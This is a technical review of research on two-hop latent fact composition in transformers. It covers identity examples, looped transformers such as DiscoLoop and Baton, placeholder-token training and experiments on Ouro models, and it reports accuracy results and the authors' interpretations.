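|---|---|---|
| With identity examples | 99.7% | 0.96 |
| Without identity examples | 0% | 0.02 |

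But their test questions contain only the subject and the second relation, as in "Russ, birth city", and never mention a spouse. A network that answers "Showing" has nearly merged Russ with Hay, and would presumably give the same answer if asked where Russ himself was born. To actually combine the two facts, the network must represent "Russ's spouse" as similar to Hay while keeping Russ distinct.

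### Do pretrained models already have this bridge?

Ordinary text gives a model plenty of practice in repeating names. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* tested whether saved versions of OLMo 2 could repeat bridge entities from a dataset of real two-hop questions, and found consistently high accuracy. The paper takes this as a sign that pretraining creates an implicit identity bridge. But a model can repeat a name by using attention to copy it from the prompt, so high accuracy doesn't show that the state it produces for "Russ's spouse" would work in place of the written name.

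The researchers also fine-tuned several pretrained models on real single facts, then gave them prompts that left out the first relation. One such prompt was a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". The probability of the correct answer, such as the author's birth city, rose for two-hop questions that the models answered correctly after fine-tuning, but only slightly for those they still got wrong. The researchers conclude that success depends on a direct link from subject to answer, as in the simple model.

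Since a novel has no birthplace, a model given this prompt might fill in the missing author and then look up the author's birthplace. The rise in probability could come from that two-step process just as easily as from a direct link.

Identity examples barely improved the accuracy of pretrained models. Lin and colleagues called the improvement "not significant" in the first version of their paper, but the later version omits this remark. The examples may have helped so little because these models could already do what the examples teach.

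The order of training might also matter, as Xu and colleagues found in experiments on analogies. In these, a model learns that a chair and a sofa share a use and that a sofa is furniture, then has to infer that a chair is furniture. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 84% of cases when it learned all the facts together, but in only 34% when the facts that completed the similarity came last. In their theory, identity examples play the same part in two-hop reasoning as similarity facts do in analogies. If this carries over to larger models, identity examples may come too late if a model has already learned the single facts.

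### Do identity examples count as exposure?

An identity example contains only the bridge entity, so it involves no document co-occurrence. It also doesn't use the birthplace in a two-hop question, so it isn't compositional exposure as defined here. The success of these examples at C = 1 shows that a small network can answer a held-out two-hop question correctly without either kind of exposure. The direct link is enough to produce the answer, so the network may not have carried out two lookups.

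Identity examples may still supply part of what a two-hop example would. They train the network on Hay as an input and an output at the same time, which encourages it to represent Hay similarly in both roles. But broadening the definition of exposure to include this might also admit any text that mentions Hay twice. Almost every entity in a model's training data would then count as exposed, and a lack of exposure could no longer explain why models combine some facts and not others.

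Balesni and colleagues print a sample of the data from the experiment on Russ and Hay, in which the question "In which city was Hay born?" has the answer "Hay was born in Showing." The model has to repeat "Hay" from the question, much as in an identity example. The training data included questions of this kind about the test people too, but latent accuracy was still zero. Learning to repeat a name from the question was evidently not enough to make the result of the first hop usable in the second.

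## What happens when the same layers are used twice

The order in which a network stores its facts should stop mattering if the network can read them all again after it has found the bridge entity. A looped transformer makes this possible by running one block of layers several times, and each pass takes the previous pass's output as its input:

h(r+1) = f(h(r))

Here f is the whole block and h(r) stands for the internal states after pass r. Back-patching runs some layers of an already trained model a second time, whereas a looped transformer is trained with that second run from the start.

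Suppose a block of four layers stores Russ's marriage in layer 3 and Hay's birthplace in layer 2, which is the wrong order for a single pass. The input is "Russ, spouse, birth city".

| Pass and layer | What happens |
|---|---|
| First pass, layer 2 | The birthplace lookup runs, but the network has not found Hay yet |
| First pass, layer 3 | The network retrieves "Hay" at the position of "spouse" |
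| Second pass, layer 1 | Attention at the last position reads the state that stands for Hay |
| Second pass, layer 2 | The birthplace lookup runs again and can now retrieve "Showing" |

An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much computation as the looped network, but its sixth layer has its own weights and may not store the birthplace. In the looped network, the two facts can be stored at any depth, as long as the first lookup finishes during the first pass. If the looped network still fails when that condition is met, the order in which the layers store the facts can't be the reason.

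Researchers have to check that condition because a lookup may need more than one pass. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) found in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* that when training rewarded only the last pass, facts became readable gradually, and later still in networks with more to memorise. Rewarding every pass removed the delay.

### Held-out facts on the second pass

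*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (April 2026) tests three kinds of generalisation. In-distribution generalisation is answering new questions about in-distribution facts, systematic generalisation is combining held-out facts, and depth extrapolation is answering questions with more hops than any in training.

For the first two, the researchers used the same design as Wang and colleagues, whose network with shared weights had already learned to combine some held-out facts. They trained a four-layer block that ran one, two, four or eight times.

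With one pass through its four layers, the network is an ordinary transformer, and it never learned to combine held-out facts. With two passes it learned to do so after about 7,000 epochs (an epoch is one run through the training data), and with four passes after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer is as deep as two passes through the block, but it scored zero on these facts however long it trained, so the gain did not come from depth alone.

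Training went through three stages. The network first memorised its training questions, giving right answers even though the bridge entity was not reliably readable. It then learned to answer new questions about in-distribution facts. It began to combine held-out facts only once it could answer those new questions almost perfectly.

In the ordinary eight-layer network, the bridge entity of a held-out question became readable only from about layer 7, and the answer never became readable. The researchers suggest that the network retrieved the bridge entity too late to use it. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' similar network had retrieved it by layer 5 and also failed.

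### Two graphs with no entities in common

*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a harder test. It uses two sets of facts, or graphs, with 500 entities each. The graphs share the same 50 relations but no entities.

| | Single facts in training | Two-hop examples in training | Two-hop test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph A | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Graph B | 5,000 | None | 2,000 |

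No entity in graph B served as a bridge during training, and the same was true of Hay. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, by contrast, the training data could include two-hop examples in which the same bridge entity led to other facts.

After 3,000 epochs, a looped transformer with two passes answered 71.1% of the new questions about graph A and 8.3% of those about graph B. An ordinary transformer of the same depth scored below 20% on graph A and about 0% on graph B. Looping therefore helped, but the looped model still got most of the new questions about graph B wrong.

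Fu and colleagues then read the network's predictions after the first pass. The network could already recall every single fact from both graphs, so one pass through the block was enough for any lookup. On two-hop questions, it gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 for both graphs. But it answered only 8.8% of its two-hop training questions correctly at that point, compared with 100% after the second pass, so most of the composition happened in the second pass. The network still failed on nine out of ten questions about graph B, even though it had found the bridge entity by the end of the first pass and could access the second fact again in the second.

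They conclude that looping fixes storage but not representation. The block receives the vectors of written names on its first pass and its own output on its second, and the two differ. The cosine similarity between the state for the bridge entity and that entity's input vector was only 0.33 in graph A and 0.27 in graph B. A gap that small between the graphs can hardly explain the difference between 71% and 8%, but the researchers also ran an intervention. Without any further training, they changed the state h at the position of the first relation between the two passes:

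h ← (1 − α) h + α E(b)

E(b) is the normalised input vector of the entity b that ranked first at that position. Accuracy on graph B rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α = 0.1, and accuracy on both graphs came close to 100% with α at about 0.5. The entity, the position and the later layers were unchanged, so the form of the state must have been the obstacle.

It is less clear why the plain loop in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* did so much better on held-out facts. Fu and colleagues point out that its bridge entities may have been familiar from other examples. It also had about seven two-hop examples for each fact, while *DiscoLoop* had one, or two if only graph A is counted. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) doubled the examples to four for each fact in graph A. Their plain loop then answered every question about graph A, but at most about 7% of those about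 graph B. They did not test seven examples per fact.

### Feeding the bridge entity back as a word

DiscoLoop, the architecture that gives the paper its name, makes this kind of correction part of the network. After every pass except the last, it applies the unembedding step at each position to get a probability for every token v. It then uses those probabilities to average the tokens' input vectors:

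Φ(h) = Σ p(v | h) E(v)

If the network assigns nearly all its probability to Hay as the bridge entity, Φ(h) is almost exactly the vector for the written word "Hay". The network adds a normalised copy of this vector to the existing state, so the next pass receives both. The second lookup therefore gets much of the information that a written intermediate step would provide, without the network generating any text.

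Fu and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on both graphs, which rose sharply around epoch 500. They repeated the test with English sentences such as "Finley's teacher's wife is Charlie". DiscoLoop reached nearly 100% on graph A and about 95% on graph B. The plain loop reached about 90% on graph A but failed on graph B, especially when the relations appeared in reverse order in the question ("the wife of the teacher of Finley"). On three-hop questions about graph B, DiscoLoop scored roughly 65% with three passes, while the plain loop stayed near zero.

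Zhang and Chen could not reproduce the success. They ran DiscoLoop 32 times with various settings, and it never learned to answer questions about graph B. Their networks memorised the two-hop training answers in the first pass. Because DiscoLoop feeds a prediction back at every position, including the one where the answer appears, the second pass could copy the memorised answer. When Zhang and Chen switched off the feedback at that position, accuracy on graph B was 97% in one run and 100% in another. They don't know why the original networks avoided this copying, since Fu and colleagues do not give the model size or training settings for the synthetic task.

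Zhang and Chen found the same failure that DiscoLoop was meant to repair. Their plain loop scored 78% on graph A and 0% on graph B. They also tested the explanation in their own architecture, Baton, which puts the vector for the bridge entity in a separate slot that only later positions can read. One version, which stored the entity's input vector in the slot, answered 99% of the questions about graph B. They predicted that it would fail if the slot held the raw internal state instead, and accuracy on graph B fell to 2%. The model still got the first hop right on at least 99.9% of those questions, and it still scored 92% on graph A. It had evidently learned to use raw states for entities that had served as bridges in training, but not for the others.

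These Baton results come from training only on predicting the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. When Zhang and Chen trained the same version of Baton on every token, its accuracy on graph B peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%. It still recalled the single facts and nearly always found the bridge entity, so the errors arose in the second hop. Some of the damage came from training the model to predict the relation, such as "birth city", that follows "Russ's spouse's". Learning this target seemed to interfere with the second lookup. Dropping it delayed the decline but did not prevent it under ordinary training.

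### How far extra passes go

To test depth extrapolation, *Loop, Think, & Generalize* used a smaller graph with 200 entities and 10 relations. Training began with two-hop questions and added longer ones whenever accuracy on new questions reached 95%. The longer test questions used facts that had already appeared in compositions, so they tested chain length rather than the use of held-out facts.

| Passes in training | Longest questions learned in training | Longest questions answered with extra passes |
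|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops |

The networks struggled with longer questions when they ran only as many passes as in training. Extra passes at test time helped only networks trained with more than four passes. Training with a random number of passes, between two and eight, let a network learn questions with more than 20 hops.

A network that answers 16-hop questions in eight passes must resolve two hops per pass on average, so the example with one lookup per pass is too simple for it. If a four-layer block does two lookups in sequence, the order of the facts inside the block could matter again, unless the block stores each fact at more than one depth.

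Too many passes also do harm, which the paper calls overthinking. The right answer's lead over the closest alternative grew with each pass up to a peak and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer questions, so further passes were more likely to lead to wrong answers on these. The network trained with a varying number of passes did not improve beyond about 15 passes. The results also depended on how training began. In five runs of a five-pass network with standard random starting weights, extra passes helped in some runs but not in others, and several runs got worse with more passes.

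Results looked much better on an earlier version of the dataset. Networks trained on up to 40 hops did well even at 80, but activation patching showed that they relied mostly on the last few relations in the question. The researchers then rebuilt the data so that each relation leads from every entity to a different one, and the last few relations were no longer enough to determine the answer.

### What a gain from looping can prove

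If a looped network finds the bridge entity early enough to look up the second fact but still fails, the order of the layers storing the facts cannot explain the failure. Success is harder to interpret because sharing weights between passes changes more than the order.

Using the same layers twice changes the training signal. In an ordinary transformer, training on single facts teaches the upper layers little about those facts, but in a looped network it trains the same weights that the second hop will use. Looping also pushes the network's inputs and outputs towards a common form, as it did in the looped network in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. Finally, a looped network has fewer weights than an ordinary one of the same depth, which leaves less room for memorising two-hop answers. Comparing the two at equal depth does not separate any of these effects from the effect of layer order.

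*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, from October 2026, gets a similar gain without looping. Its GPT-2-like model has eight layers that each run once, and only the training data changes. In a question such as "Russ, spouse, birth city", the model forms the bridge entity, "Hay", at the second position and reads the second relation at the third. The training data therefore repeats each single-hop fact with a meaningless placeholder token in front, so that "Hay" and "birth city" also occupy the second and third positions. The extra examples contain no new two-hop questions.

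On a graph with 200 entities and 20 relations, the model eventually answered all the questions about held-out facts correctly. Without the extra examples, its accuracy on these questions stayed near zero. Three variations of the experiment tested which parts of the new training data the model needed.

| Training data | Two-hop questions about held-out facts |
|---|---|
| Placeholder examples for all facts | Full success |
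| Placeholder examples for held-out facts only | Failure |
| Placeholder examples for all in-distribution facts but only some held-out facts | Partial success |
| Placeholder examples for all facts, but no two-hop examples | Failure, and also on in-distribution facts |

Seeing a held-out fact in the position of a second hop was enough only when the in-distribution facts also appeared in that format. In the study's interpretation, those in-distribution facts link the format to the two-hop examples. On a graph with ten times as many entities and relations, accuracy on held-out facts rose much later and had not reached 100% when training stopped.

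A network can therefore learn to use a fact as a second hop without reusing its layers and without seeing that fact in a two-hop example. This is evidence against the claims that such an example is strictly necessary and that one pass through the layers is too few. The study reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether storage or representation explains the result. The placeholder examples may have led the network to store the held-out facts in its upper layers, or they may have made its representation of the written name "Hay" more like the result of a first hop.

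### Looped models trained on ordinary text

Ouro is a family of looped language models that were pretrained on ordinary text and run their layers four times for each token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced them, reports that reusing layers does not help a model memorise more facts. But in controlled tests on synthetic facts, looped models needed fewer examples to learn to answer multi-hop questions.

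In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) tested the released Ouro models on two-hop questions whose facts were in the prompt. Each prompt contained a list of which of four people had which box and what colour was in each box, and ended with a question about the colour in one person's box.

| | Two-hop accuracy after pass 1 | Two-hop accuracy after pass 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 58.3% | 93.8% |
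| Ouro-2.6B | 65.3% | 99.5% |

The models answered at least 95% of the one-hop questions correctly from the first pass, so most of the improvement was in combining the two facts. Both facts were in the prompt, so the depth at which a model stores facts played no part. Looping can therefore improve two-hop accuracy even when storage order is not an obstacle. A similar gain on stored facts would not prove that storage order had been limiting the model.

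Mu and Wang traced much of the improvement to attention queries, the vectors a model uses to select which positions to attend to. They took the queries from the final position in pass 3 and inserted them into pass 1, without changing the states at earlier positions. This corrected 90% of the questions that the smaller model got wrong after pass 1 but right after pass 3, and 97% in the larger model. Queries from a different question corrected only 24% and 21%, about the rate expected from guessing among four colours.

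On more natural questions, with the relevant passages in the prompt, the same intervention corrected 34% of such errors in the larger model. Using another question's queries corrected 19%. The intervention made almost no difference in the smaller model, although three passes had raised that model's accuracy from 78% to 93%.

Fu and colleagues also pretrained three looped models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web and mathematical text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, and the plain loop averaged 49.3. Those benchmarks cover general knowledge and comprehension, so they don't show whether DiscoLoop is better at combining stored facts.

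Repeating the Russ and Hay experiment with Ouro would be a more direct test. The model would learn the two facts from separate documents, and the researchers would read its prediction after each pass. If "Hay" were readable after the first pass but accuracy stayed at chance after the fourth, the order of the stored facts could not explain the failure.
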